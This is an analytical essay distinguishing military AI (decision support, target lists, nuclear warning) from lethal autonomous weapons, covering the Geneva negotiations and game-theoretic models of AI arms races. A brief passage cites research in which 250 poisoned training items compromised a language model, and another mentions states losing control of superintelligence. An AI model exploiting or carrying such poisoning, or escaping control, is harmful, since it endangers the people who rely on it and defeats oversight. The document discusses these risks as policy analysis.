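# Military AI and the AI arms race as a subject distinct from lethal autonomous weapons

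## Military AI, autonomous weapons and arms races defined

Military AI means any use of artificial intelligence (AI) by armed forces, from ordering spare parts to guiding weapons. Unal and Richard (2024) point out in *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a paper for the UN's disarmament office, that governments have no common definition of AI. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), uses the term broadly for any technique that lets computers or robots do what once took human thought, such as making sense of an image or a sentence.

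For most of the past decade, diplomats discussing military AI focused on one application, weapons that select their own targets. According to Bruun and colleagues, other uses have received sustained attention only since 2023. Popular usage is even less precise, with people saying "military AI" when they mean killer robots and "arms race" when they mean competition among software companies. A good deal of disagreement about policy arises because people use the same words for different things.

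### What armed forces use AI for

On its *Frequently asked questions* page on military AI, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, lists autonomous weapons, decision-support systems, cyber operations, logistics, surveillance and intelligence analysis. Nuclear command and control belongs with them because of the harm an error there could cause.

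Intelligence analysis turns raw material such as satellite pictures, intercepted calls and drone video into knowledge about an opponent. Unal and Richard mention early detection of troop movements. For example, a program might compare this morning's image of a garrison with last week's and flag that forty vehicles have left.

A decision-support system is software that gives people information, forecasts or recommendations and leaves them to act. People worry most about systems that produce ranked lists of suggested targets. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a SIPRI report, distinguishes three functions of such software: describing a situation by filtering and flagging information, predicting what comes next (where enemy troops will move, for example), and prescribing an action. One program may perform one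 or more of these functions. Earlier military decision-support systems, known as "expert systems", followed rules that programmers wrote by hand. The current debate concerns systems that learn patterns from large amounts of data, including large language models, the technology behind chatbots.

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. UN texts use the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS. *What are LAWS?*, a page from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, describes one candidate, the loitering munition, as a drone with a built-in warhead that waits around an area until it has a target. Either an operator on the ground or the drone's own sensors may find the target. The drone fits the definition only if its sensors find the target and it then attacks without further human action.

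Cyber operations attack or defend computer networks. Armed forces already use AI defensively, for instance to detect an intruder from unusual traffic, and Unal and Richard note that researchers are studying whether software could also respond to the intruder on its own. The ICRC is concerned that AI could increase the scale of cyberattacks and the damage to civilian infrastructure.

Logistics is possibly among the most useful military applications of AI. For example, a program can use engine data to predict that a truck will need a new gearbox before it breaks down. But many of the states that sent the UN secretary-general their views on military AI for a 2025 report saw the gravest risks in AI that supports decisions to use force.

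Nuclear command and control is the system of people, sensors and communications through which a state orders, uses or withholds nuclear weapons. Software that sorted infrared satellite signals into missile launches and harmless heat sources would be part of this system, even though it would not launch weapons. According to Bruun and colleagues, Secretary-General António Guterres used the same 2025 report to urge every nuclear-armed state to agree that humans, not machines, would make any decision on nuclear use. That agreement would still permit the warning software, and its errors could still reach the people making the decision.

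### The targeting cycle

Armed forces divide an attack into steps that include setting aims, finding targets, attacking them and assessing the result. The number of steps varies by doctrine, but Blanchard and Bruun condense several published doctrines, including those of the US Air Force and NATO, into four phases. In a hypothetical example of these phases, an army wants to weaken the enemy's artillery.

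In phase 1, commanders set the goal, such as halving the number of shells that reach the enemy's guns. Blanchard and Bruun thought in 2025 that AI that could really help at this level was more an aspiration than a fact. They allow that AI may have an indirect influence, since commanders who have used it in war games may choose different goals afterwards.

In phase 2, staff officers identify targets, draw up lists and choose the means of attack. Much of the AI for intelligence analysis and decision support is used here. One program searches satellite images for ammunition depots, another ranks the depots by how much traffic they handle, and a third maps nearby hospitals and water mains so that the staff can estimate the harm to civilians. When the targets are people, software may nominate someone because their habits, as recorded in the data, resemble those of other suspects. Language models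 have entered this phase too. Blanchard and Bruun cite an American company that advertised a chatbot to help choose the munition for destroying a given target. The staff might also conclude that a cyber operation against the depot's dispatching computers would work better than a bomb, so AI for cyber operations can be among the means they consider.

In phase 3, the execution of the mission, forces locate the particular person or object and attack. An autonomous weapon operates only in this phase. Forces also use decision support here, for example to track a moving target or, with the help of logistics data, to see which aircraft is armed and available. According to press accounts that Blanchard and Bruun draw on, an Israeli system called "Where's Daddy?" uses mobile-phone location data to alert operators when a target they have already chosen reaches a particular place.

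In phase 4 the army assesses the result. Software can compare pictures from before and after the strike and estimate whether the depot still works. If it does, the depot goes back on the list.

In real operations, the phases overlap, repeat and sometimes run at once. Force is applied in phase 3, but the decision to apply it can begin in any of the first three phases, so an officer who approves a strike may be acting on a ranking that a program produced days earlier. Much of military AI is used outside the targeting cycle, for example to predict gearbox failures, defend an army's own networks and give early warning of a nuclear attack.

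### Where the categories overlap

Some autonomous weapons fall outside military AI because they work without AI. A landmine explodes when it senses pressure, without anyone deciding at that moment whom it will kill, so some classifications count it as an autonomous weapon. UNODA lists mines among the most common weapons with autonomous functions, although they contain no AI. UNODA also says that autonomous weapons do not require AI, since a fixed sequence of triggers and responses can be enough.

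The target-ranking program from phase 2 is the opposite case, because it is AI and may greatly affect who dies, but it is not a weapon. So neither category contains the other. They overlap in systems such as a drone that uses machine learning to recognise and attack vehicles, but each also includes much that the other does not.

Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems also differ in what people decide. People who use an autonomous weapon decide in general terms and in advance, for example to attack launchers of a certain type in a certain area for the next two hours. The weapon then finds the particular launcher. With decision support, a person chooses the particular target after seeing the software's output. If the software mistakes a milk lorry for a missile launcher, an autonomous weapon will attack the lorry unless something stops it, whereas a decision-support system does harm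 only if someone believes the output and acts on it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, weakens this protection, and an operator who approves everything on the screen provides very little.

Some equipment can fall on either side of this line. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the American Patriot air-defence missile system. In manual mode, the system detects and selects a target, and the operator decides whether to engage it. In "auto-fire" mode, the same hardware engages the target by itself. They conclude that how a system is classified can depend on its configuration, its rules of engagement and the command it operates under.

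The transcript of preparations for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records that, after years of dispute, a group of government experts adopted a characterisation of lethal autonomous weapons by consensus on 4 September 2026. In a session shortly before the adoption, also transcribed by the United Nations, the group's chair explained that the wording depends on what a system can do, not on what its designers intended it to do. On that reading, a Patriot battery would probably count as a lethal autonomous weapon even while its crew keeps it in manual mode.

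International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to both autonomous weapons and other military AI. It obliges armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid excessive civilian harm, and the International Committee of the Red Cross holds that these duties cover every means and method of warfare, including AI.

### Three competitions called an AI race

An arms race is a competition in which rival states build up military power in response to one another. The standard example is the naval competition between Britain and Germany before 1914. Germany expanded its fleet, Britain became alarmed and built more battleships, and Germany then built more of its own. This can happen even if neither side wants war. In a security dilemma, one state's defensive measures make another feel less safe, so the other arms too.

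The ICRC's page opens by stating that an arms race is under way in new technologies of warfare, including AI. This is a competition between armed forces in military uses, measured by systems in service, budgets and trained crews. A navy that buys drone defences because its rival bought drones fits the definition of an arms race, but two navies that buy route-planning software because it has become cheap are only modernising at the same time. The purchases alone do not show whether the navies are responding to each other.

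A much larger contest concerns AI as a general technology. States and companies compete over models, researchers, customers and compute, the processing power, supplied by specialised chips, that training and running AI require. Bruun and colleagues call China and the United States the two leading AI powers, but many of the fiercest rivals are firms in the same country, and a better translation program in one state does not by itself make its neighbour less safe. The UN separates civilian from military AI, and the mandates of its new scientific panel on AI and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance cover only non-military uses. But the same technology can serve both. Scale AI built the munitions chatbot in phase 2 on a general-purpose language model from Meta, the owner of Facebook.

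"AI arms race" can also mean the race to superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. People who use the term this way usually assume that whoever gets there first would gain a lasting and perhaps decisive lead. On that assumption, the race has an end point, which the naval race never had, and private laboratories are leading competitors even though they command no troops. Such a lead would change the military balance even if nobody had set out to build a weapon. But competitors have much less to gain from hurrying if the runner-up would have a similar system a few months later.

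Evidence about one of these competitions is weak evidence about the others. A jump in spending on data centres is some evidence about the general technology, but very little about how many armed drones an army has bought. Remedies for one competition are also hard to apply to the others. A complete ban on autonomous weapons would still allow a laboratory to train any model.

### Forums and open questions

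Governments discuss these matters in several forums. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a Geneva treaty whose 128 states parties decide by consensus. Its Group of Governmental Experts has worked on autonomous weapons since 2017 and, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), will continue drafting in 2027 and 2028. The First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which handles disarmament and international security, decides by vote, so a single state cannot block a decision. REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) is a series of summits that the Netherlands and South Korea began in 2023 to discuss military AI as a whole.

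Such forums can produce anything from confidence-building measures to binding limits. A confidence-building measure, such as giving notice of an exercise with autonomous drones, lowers the risk of misunderstanding without limiting any weapon. A binding limit raises the problem of verification, or how each party checks that the others are keeping the agreement. Inspectors can count missile launchers, but it is much harder to tell from the outside whether a launcher's software allows it to fire by itself.

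Three questions follow. The first is whether military AI needs its own policy, or whether rules on autonomous weapons, together with existing humanitarian law, would cover most of what matters. The second is whether the term "arms race" helps predict how states will behave or only makes the debate more heated. The third is which national strategies and arms-control proposals belong in an account of military AI, since some government strategies deal with armies, others with chips and others with superintelligence.

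## What rules on autonomous weapons leave out

Unintended harm from military AI can come through the decision-support software that armed forces use in targeting as well as through autonomous weapons, so rules on those weapons alone may not be enough. Blanchard and Bruun compared the two on how much of the targeting cycle each covers, how each can go wrong, what legal questions each raises, and what governments could do about each.

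Autonomous weapons and other military AI have much the same technical faults, and the important differences are in what happens after an error. Users often cannot see why the software produced a given output. The data may be poor, or an enemy may have tampered with it. Software that works well in open desert may fail in a snowy town, and the people using it may notice only after serious harm.

### One mistake by two routes

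Take again the milk lorry that a program mistakes for a missile launcher. Suppose the program reports a 94 per cent match.

In one version, the program is inside a loitering munition that a commander has sent to patrol a stretch of countryside for two hours and attack any launcher it finds. It finds the lorry and dives. Nobody on the commander's staff sees the picture, so any mistake they made was before launch, perhaps in not asking what else uses that road. According to Blanchard and Bruun, this is why precautions for autonomous weapons either set limits in advance or give a supervisor a way to stop the attack.

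In the other version, the same program scans drone pictures at headquarters, and the lorry appears as number 17 on a list of 40 suggested targets. An officer approves it and an aircraft bombs it. Useful precautions here help the officer to doubt the program, but the software makes doubt harder in two ways. It speeds up the work, so the officer has less time per target and may approve the strike before better information arrives. It also simplifies what the officer sees. A program designed to remove clutter so that staff can concentrate may remove the dairy's name from the side of the lorry, misleading the officer even though it is working as intended.

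If an officer approves every target a system recommends, the system is in effect an autonomous weapon. Blanchard and Bruun think this could happen with systems like Habsora ("the Gospel"), which Israel has reportedly used in Gaza to recommend targets quickly while leaving formal approval to a person.

The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) in Geneva has drafted rules that concern the munition. Its *Rolling text* (2025), a working draft dated 18 December, would have states limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. It would also have them conduct realistic testing and take measures against automation bias. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed adding to a later draft a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a restriction of targets to objects that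 are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Existing law matters too, chiefly Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war.

| Rule | Autonomous munition | Approved target list |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva draft: limits on targets, area, duration and number of attacks | Applies; would cap the damage but probably not save this lorry | Does not apply |
| Geneva draft: realistic testing | Applies; the best chance of preventing the error | Does not apply |
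| Geneva draft: measures against automation bias | Applies, though nobody is looking at the lorry | Does not apply, though an officer is looking at it |
| ICRC proposal: only objects that are military by nature | The commander's order complies, since launchers qualify | Does not apply |
| Protocol I: verify the target | Applies; lawyers dispute who must do what | Applies to the officer |
| Protocol I: legal review of new weapons | Applies | Uncertain |

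The ICRC's additions would not have protected the driver in the example. Restricting a weapon to tanks makes it less likely to hit something that has returned to civilian use, since a tank, unlike a bus carrying troops, does not switch between military and civilian roles. But the commander did restrict the munition to launchers, and the software misapplied that restriction. The ban on targeting people would not have helped either, because the munition was looking for a vehicle.

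The Geneva draft's rules don't cover the list, because they all concern weapons that act without a human operator. The oddest is the clause on automation bias, which applies to a munition that shows no one anything before it strikes, but not to the officer with 40 entries to review.

The two routes can also be combined. An officer might approve the lorry from the list, and the staff might then send a munition that finds its own way to that vehicle. Later versions of the Geneva text exclude a system when the people planning or carrying out the attack determine the specific target. If approving a suggestion counts as determining the target, one click is enough to put the munition outside the rules. In a United Nations transcript of the September 2026 session, the chair explained that the exclusion for groups of targets covers groups that the personnel "have themselves determined". A strict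 reader could argue that an officer who approves a machine's list without scrutiny has determined nothing, while a state that wanted its munition outside the rules would argue that approval is enough. This is probably the most serious gap in the text.

### How far existing law fills the gap

In both versions of the story, Protocol I requires those who plan or decide on the attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military.

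Aurel Sari, a law professor at the University of Exeter, breaks the duty into four tasks in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). The attacker must gather information, judge how reliable it is, decide whether a possible target is lawful, and confirm that the object about to be struck is that target. The officer with the list can do all four. The commander who launches the munition can decide in advance that missile launchers are lawful targets and how close a match the software must find. But no particular vehicle is in view at launch, so only the munition can do the last task.

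Sari concludes that the duty continues after launch and that the machine must carry out part of it. The ICRC holds that people must make every legal judgement themselves, before they activate the weapon, and that strict limits on time, place and target make this possible. Sari objects that this position, followed through, would make every autonomous weapon illegal, though the ICRC itself wants to ban only some of them. The objection has force, but Sari's own solutions are also difficult. The weapon could hand control back to an operator, which is slow. It could make the legal assessment itself, but it is widely agreed that current systems cannot weigh civilian harm against military gain. Or it could break off whenever civilians or civilian objects might be at risk, which would waste many attacks. This last option would not have saved the lorry, because the software identified it as a launcher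 on an empty road and so would have detected no risk to civilians.

How much the law allows the officer to trust automated tools is unsettled. Blanchard and Bruun find broad agreement that commanders may rely on them to some extent, within limits. The debate on autonomous weapons has hardly touched whether a 94 per cent score is a good enough reason to bomb something, because participants worried about whether users could foresee and control what the weapon would do.

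Legal review has a similar gap. Article 36 of Protocol I requires states to check whether new weapons, means and methods of warfare are lawful. An autonomous weapon plainly needs this review, but a ranking program may not. The ICRC has argued that software should be reviewed if it is built into a weapon or influences how forces use one.

With either system, a later investigation may find that the cause is spread over designers, data suppliers, testers and users, and that nobody can explain the output. With a list, investigators may also have to trace the cause back to an analysis that someone fed into the software weeks before. Existing law therefore covers the officer in principle but leaves out nearly everything practical, such as what the officer must look at and what records the army must keep.

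### The dispute over "lethal" and "identify"

The Geneva text opens with a characterisation of lethal autonomous weapons systems. The rules that follow cover the systems that fit this characterisation, so states have argued over single words in it.

The subject's official name includes the word "lethal", but states disagree about whether a weapon must be lethal to be covered. A September 2025 draft defined "lethal" as capable of killing a person, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, a newsletter on the talks. Under that draft, a weapon that met the definition was still covered when used only to destroy objects. The chair later removed the definition, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*.

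The argument came back in the last session, when the chair proposed describing the systems as engaging targets "with lethal force". According to the transcript of 1 September from the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Israel and Greece supported the phrase. Belgium warned that it could exclude cyber weapons and less-than-lethal weapons. Denmark pointed out that the law of war has no test of lethality. Japan accepted the phrase as long as a separate paragraph included systems that do not cause loss of life.

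The words "with lethal force" in a definition of autonomous weapons would probably exclude a robot that chooses whom to hit with rubber bullets and a program that picks power stations and shuts them down. They would still cover a missile that destroys an unmanned radar, because the missile could have killed someone. Switzerland suggested "with force" instead, which Norway, Canada and Belgium said they could accept. That wording would cover the robot, but it would cover the program only if shutting down a computer counts as force. Without either phrase, any weapon that met the other conditions would qualify.

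Adding "identify" to a definition of autonomous weapons narrows it, because a weapon must then identify targets as well as select and engage them. A Pentagon directive that the Congressional Research Service (2026) summarises covers weapons that can "select and engage" targets. The Geneva group moved to the same two verbs in May 2025, then went back to "identify, select, and engage" in December. If operators mark a dozen vehicles as launchers and the weapon chooses which three to hit, a state could argue that the December text does not apply, because people identified the targets. A delegation raised this kind of system in another session that the United Nations transcribed. The chair tried to address the concern with a paragraph under which a weapon still meets the definition when a human sets the parameters of its targets.

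A bill in the U.S. Congress instead uses the phrase "identify, select, or engage". Read literally, this covers a weapon that does any one of the three on its own. A homing missile that follows an aircraft the pilot has chosen would arguably count because it engages on its own, and so might a weapon whose sensors identify vehicles but which cannot fire without an order.

Sari would drop "identify" and treat identifying as part of selecting. People always do some of the identifying, if only by describing what a launcher looks like and setting how close a match the software must find. An autonomous weapon always does some too, so the word can't distinguish the human's role from the weapon's. This seems right, and dropping the word would also stop states from escaping the rules by giving an operator a token identification task.

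For Sari, the difference between them is who picks the specific target, and the delegates in Geneva also spent much of their time on that question. Norway gave the example of "that convoy of enemy tanks moving down that road", which is a specific group, so a weapon sent against it would fall outside the text. A weapon sent to find three named fighters in different parts of the battlefield would fall inside, because they are not a specific group. Some states wanted the exclusion to apply only if people had also decided the moment or the circumstances of the attack. Israel replied that the critical judgement is over once a human has picked the target. China observed that weapons with passive triggers have existed since the First World War and that nobody using them knows the moment of attack in advance, so the condition would bring many weapons that are not autonomous under the text.

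No version of the wording would bring in the officer's list, since a list engages nothing.

### Matters outside both categories

A state could adopt the broadest Geneva wording, add a good rule on target lists, and still have no policy on several of the uses of military AI that alarm people most. Blanchard and Bruun's report does not help much here because they set security issues aside to compare like with like.

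Rules on autonomous weapons cover only some cyber operations. A program that chooses machines to wreck might count as an autonomous weapon under some of the wordings above. A program that copies documents, or stays in a network in case of war, would not, because it neither attacks anything nor proposes a target.

Rules on autonomous weapons leave out almost all of nuclear command. Early-warning software resembles the decision-support software used to draw up target lists, but rules for those lists cover questions such as whether a vehicle is civilian. They would do little to help a president who has eleven minutes to decide whether a report of forty incoming missiles is true.

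The Geneva drafts do not cover escalation because they build on humanitarian law, which regulates how parties fight. An autonomous weapon that destroys a military radar on a tense border, harming no civilians, may comply with every rule in the drafts and still start a war. So may an officer who carefully checks the radar on a target list and approves the strike. More accurate software does not remove this danger, because both strikes hit their intended target.

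Proliferation gets some attention. The December 2025 draft would have states agree not to make or transfer autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully, but they could still sell any others. The ICRC warns that armed groups, criminals and police forces could acquire weapons built to target people. Neither addresses the spread of programs that rank targets, which can be sent across a border as files.

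### Three options for governments

Blanchard and Bruun set out three ways to deal with decision support in targeting.

States could add AI decision support to the talks on autonomous weapons. Diplomats there have spent a decade on how people and machines share targeting decisions, and some of their ideas, such as audit trails and a responsible chain of command, would carry over easily. But the talks began with worries about drones and robotics and have avoided singling out particular technologies, so delegates have had less reason to discuss training data, surveillance, or what hospitals and police forces have learned about using AI safely. Decision support is also a much broader subject than weapons, so delegates would have to pick a small part of it or treat all of it thinly.

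States could start a separate process, perhaps in the First Committee, at the REAIM summits, or as a working group under the Geneva experts. This would allow discussion of human rights and of law beyond the rules on attacks. It would also take years, since states would first have to agree on what they were discussing, and it could produce rules that conflict with those on weapons. For example, a Patriot battery might come under one set of rules in manual mode and another in auto-fire mode.

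Or they could rely on general work on military AI instead of taking a specific approach. This is flexible, but it tends to produce principles with little detail. If the principle is that humans remain responsible for the use of force, the officer in the example has already satisfied it by clicking "approve".

Blanchard and Bruun think the similarities and differences would justify any of the three approaches and that the choice will depend on political appetite, though they recommend that states consider a dedicated process. This is a little unsatisfying, because on their own evidence the general approach is the weakest for target lists, since detail is missing there.

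### The case against separate treatment

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons have reason to worry about widening the subject. In August 2026 the ICRC called the Geneva draft a strong enough basis for negotiations in 2027 and urged states not to lose it. Adding target lists, cyber operations and nuclear warning would give every reluctant government more to object to. This worry has weakened since November, when, as Jurist reported, American and Russian opposition kept the review conference from agreeing a mandate to negotiate a treaty, leaving less to protect. A separate process for the other topics would also leave the Geneva text alone, although it would compete with that text for attention.

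Duplication is a more ordinary problem. Many foreign ministries have one or two people for all of this work, so a new forum makes them miss meetings elsewhere. Blanchard and Bruun suggest that separate forums exchange expertise to keep their rules consistent, which helps with contradictions but doesn't reduce the number of meetings diplomats have to attend.

Another objection is that special rules for software might help people avoid responsibility. The law now places duties on the people who plan and decide on attacks, whatever equipment they use. Under special rules, an officer might argue that the program had passed its review, while the supplier might argue that an officer had approved the strike. But they can already make these excuses today, and rules that specified who must check a program's suggestion and what record they must leave would make the excuses harder to use.

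The best argument for keeping the subjects together is that the systems merge. Besides the Patriot, Blanchard and Bruun mention experimental programmes in which decision-support software connects directly to fire control and cues a weapon for the operator. If a change of settings can turn decision support into an autonomous weapon, armies will be tempted to choose whichever of two separate treaties is more convenient. This is a good reason to write rules about what people do, such as who picks the target, what they see and how long they have to decide, and to apply those rules to both weapons and target lists. Blanchard and Bruun similarly suggest that policy could follow how tasks pass between human and machine during an operation.

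The case for treating military AI together with autonomous weapons is fairly strong for software that produces target lists, but weak for the rest of military AI. Changing a setting does not turn nuclear warning software into a loitering munition, for example. People who argue about "separate treatment" in general are often talking about different kinds of military AI.

### Whether "military AI" is too broad as well

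In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) would also drop the broader category of military AI. They survey systems that armed forces use or may soon use, from facial recognition to email assistants, and argue that a criticism of one kind often doesn't apply to another. They conclude that debates and regulations should name the particular kind of system and what it is used for.

Clearview AI offers facial recognition, where false matches and bias based on people's appearance are obvious dangers. Primer sells software that transcribes and summarises intercepted Russian speech, and it might flag a harmless local expression as suspicious. Both are "AI for intelligence analysis", but a test for one would reveal little about the other. Programs that predict when aircraft need repair may have no data from aircraft lost in catastrophic failures, so they learn mostly from those that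 came back. The Pentagon's GAMECHANGER, which searches policy documents, raises few concerns as long as it mainly finds documents and does not rewrite them, since a paraphrase can change a legal term.

Specific details also help buyers ask better questions. The maker of the Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile, advertises an algorithm trained on more than 800,000 images. Wood and colleagues calculate that this is equivalent to less than ten hours of film. The comparison is slightly unfair, because well-chosen stills vary far more than consecutive frames, but it gives a buyer reason to ask what the images showed and whether they included civilian vehicles such as milk lorries.

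One good reply is that the faults Blanchard and Bruun list, including opacity, bad data and failure in unfamiliar settings, recur across very different systems, so an army that wrote a separate testing policy for each would keep repeating itself. Wood and colleagues themselves supply some evidence for this by citing research in which as few as 250 poisoned items of training data compromised a language model. That weakness would matter equally for a chatbot that drafts emails and one that recommends munitions.

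Lists of system types also go out of date. A rule that names computer vision and language models will not cover whatever replaces them, whereas the Geneva text has lasted partly because it describes what a weapon does. A system's name also may not show how it is used. The Patriot, for example, has two roles. Wood and colleagues acknowledge that context and limits on use usually matter more than the system itself, although they leave context out because of length.

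The category "military AI" can help governments decide who should meet to discuss rules. A government that looks at all military AI can ask which uses it has no policy for, and it would find the officer's target list, which it would have missed by looking only at autonomous weapons. Wood and colleagues are right that the government needs narrower terms once it starts drafting the rules.

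## What formal models of arms races predict

Two armies that buy AI in response to each other might reach a stable balance, keep buying until one runs short of money, or go to war. Formal models help to separate these outcomes because they require explicit assumptions about what each side wants, what it knows and how it reacts. Most of these models were designed with battleships, nuclear weapons or superintelligence in mind, so their results may depend on assumptions that don't hold for the software armies buy.

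### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a physicist and a Quaker, began writing equations for the causes of war while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, gives the pair that made him known in this field:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the arms levels of two countries, and dx/dt and dy/dt are the rates at which those levels change. The numbers k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms. Richardson called a and b "fatigue", meaning how much the cost of existing arms discourages a country from buying more. The last terms, g and h, stand for grievances, which make a country arm even when its neighbour has no weapons.

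Arms levels stop changing when both right-hand sides equal zero, which happens at x = (bg + kh)/(ab − kl) and y = (lg + ah)/(ab − kl). According to the lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, this resting point is stable if ab is greater than kl, meaning that fatigue outweighs reaction. If ab is smaller than kl, arms levels move away from it.

Suppose a, b, g and h are all 1 and both countries start with nothing. If k and l are 0.5, each country settles at 1.5/0.75 = 2, where reaction adds 1, grievance adds 1 and fatigue takes away 2. If k and l are 1.2, the formula gives −5, which is an impossible level, and the build-up never stops. With time in years, each country has about 9 units after five years and 32 after ten. The threshold between settling and endless growth is at k and l equal to 1. At 0.95 the countries would still settle, but at 20 units each, and for a long time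 an observer could easily mistake their build-up for an endless one.

Countries can race without grievances. If g and h are −1, so that both countries are content, and k and l are 1.2, they will still arm without limit if each starts with more than 5 units. Richardson thought that much of what people blame on aggressive intentions is defensiveness of this kind. The outcome also depends on what each country reacts to. If each reacts only to the gap between its rival's arms and its own, the build-up always settles, however strong the reaction. A navy that wants to match its rival's drones will therefore stop adding them at some point, but it may not stop if it wants more simply because its rival has many.

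Richardson tested the equations on the defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary, which rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. The rate of growth increased almost linearly with the total, as the equations imply. But he had only four data points, and Smith notes that budgets could grow in the same way if each country's arms industry pushed them up without regard to the enemy. Later researchers have found limited evidence for stable equations of this type. India and Pakistan seemed to fit from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern broke down at about the time both became nuclear powers. Anyone who tries to fit the equations to military AI spending will have the same difficulty.

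Richardson never fixed what x and y measure, and software has no natural unit comparable to the warship. An army with a good target-ranking program can also copy it to a hundred headquarters for very little. That suggests a low value of a, which makes an endless build-up more likely, although the drones, chips and trained staff that go with the program still cost money. Smith cites an argument by the economists Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator that Richardson's approach fails when each addition to a force is worth more than the one before. There may then be several resting points, and arms control might move countries from a high one to a low one.

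The countries in Richardson's model also make no decisions. He called the equations a description of "what people would do if they did not stop to think". *Arming and Arms Races* (Fearon 2011) models two states that choose in each period whether to build one unit of arms and then whether to attack. An attacker wins if it has at least m times as many units as the defender. Both states build until neither could win by adding one unit while the other added none, which happens when each has the smallest whole number of units greater than 1/(m − 1). They stop at 1 unit each if an attacker needs three times the defender's force, at 3 if it needs 1.5 times, and at 11 if it needs 1.1 times. In a fuller version of the model, states may fight at the outset because reaching a stable level would cost too much.

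The stable level also rises with the amount a state can build before its rival notices. This is probably Fearon's most useful result for military AI, since satellites can photograph a shipyard but not a software update. However, the states in Fearon's model always know exactly how many arms the other has already built. Two states that cannot see each other's military software would not know when they had reached the stable level, so they might build past it.

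### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Game theorists study choices whose results depend on what others choose. They often describe arms races with one of two games, in which each state chooses either to arm or to hold back. The table gives one state's payoffs, where 4 is the best.

| | Both restrain | It arms alone | Both arm | It restrains alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
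| Stag hunt | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by one point if it arms, whatever its rival does. Both therefore arm and get 2, although they would each have got 3 if neither had armed. The stag hunt comes from a story by Rousseau in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to chase a rabbit. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) points out that every hunter would most like to catch the stag together, yet one who doubts the others will still go after the rabbit.

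Assurance can therefore solve a stag hunt. Suppose a state thinks its rival will restrain itself with probability p. Restraint is then worth 4p + (1 − p) and arming is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), so restraint is better if p is above one half. Inspections or a record of kept promises might raise p enough. In the prisoner's dilemma, restraint is worth 1 + 2p and arming is worth 2 + 2p, so arming is worth one point more even if the state is certain its rival will restrain itself. Only a change in the payoffs would help, such as a penalty for arming or the prospect of playing again. Jervis notes that if the game goes on indefinitely, states may give up the chance to cheat as long as others do too.

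Even in a stag hunt, a state may need very strong assurance that its rival will restrain itself. If a state that restrains itself alone will be conquered, and that outcome is worth −5 instead of 1, then p, the probability that the rival restrains itself, must exceed seven eighths. Jervis compares this to a hunter who will starve without food that day and so takes the rabbit even if he trusts his companions.

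Disagreements about an AI race are often about which row of the table applies. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma by assuming that a state's payoff is its own AI capability minus some multiple of its opponent's. On that assumption, a state that slows down to work on safety always loses. This result is largely built into the assumption, because the formula has no term for a disaster that hurts both sides.

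Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence is a "trust dilemma", which has the payoffs of a stag hunt. They accept the usual reason for racing, that the first state to build superintelligence could overpower even a nuclear-armed rival. But they say this gives the rival good reason to attack the project before it is finished. Losing control of the system would also threaten the state that built it, and keeping control would give a few people there enormous power. They conclude that a state weighing these dangers should prefer mutual restraint to a race. A government confident of winning quickly and safely, however, could still prefer victory to restraint.

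Ordinary military software is usually closer to the prisoner's dilemma, because a navy that plans its routes better than another gains something and no disaster threatens both. But navies buy software every year, so each can respond to the other's purchases, while a state that has lost a race to superintelligence may be unable to respond. Automated nuclear warning looks more like a stag hunt, because a false alarm in either country could destroy both.

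Governments may also overlook the best outcome. In 1903 a British army memorandum compared what would happen if Britain, Russia or both built a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. It recommended building one but, as Jervis observes, left out the case in which neither country did.

### Whether AI favours attack

Jervis thought how severe a security dilemma is depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. If 50 cents of defence offsets a dollar of attack, a state can respond to a rival's extra $100 million with $50 million, the rival can respond to that with $25 million, and the increases shrink towards zero. If attack has the advantage, each response must be larger than the last.

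Mistaken beliefs can have the same effect. Bismarck's quick victories persuaded most European leaders before 1914 that the attacker would win the next war too. They armed heavily and planned to strike first, but trenches and machine guns gave the defender the advantage.

It is hard to say whether AI favours attack, partly because the answer depends on how it is used. AI can help attackers find holes in a computer network or help the owner close them. It could coordinate a swarm of attacking drones or make it cheaper to shoot the swarm down. The claim that AI favours attack is therefore too general to put into a model. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports fears that AI could locate missile submarines and mobile launchers, which would give a state a reason to strike first. It also cites James Fearon's more recent argument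 that countermeasures could defeat such efforts, even those of a superintelligence. But the paper adds that a state that wrongly fears a disarming strike may still be quick to fire in a crisis.

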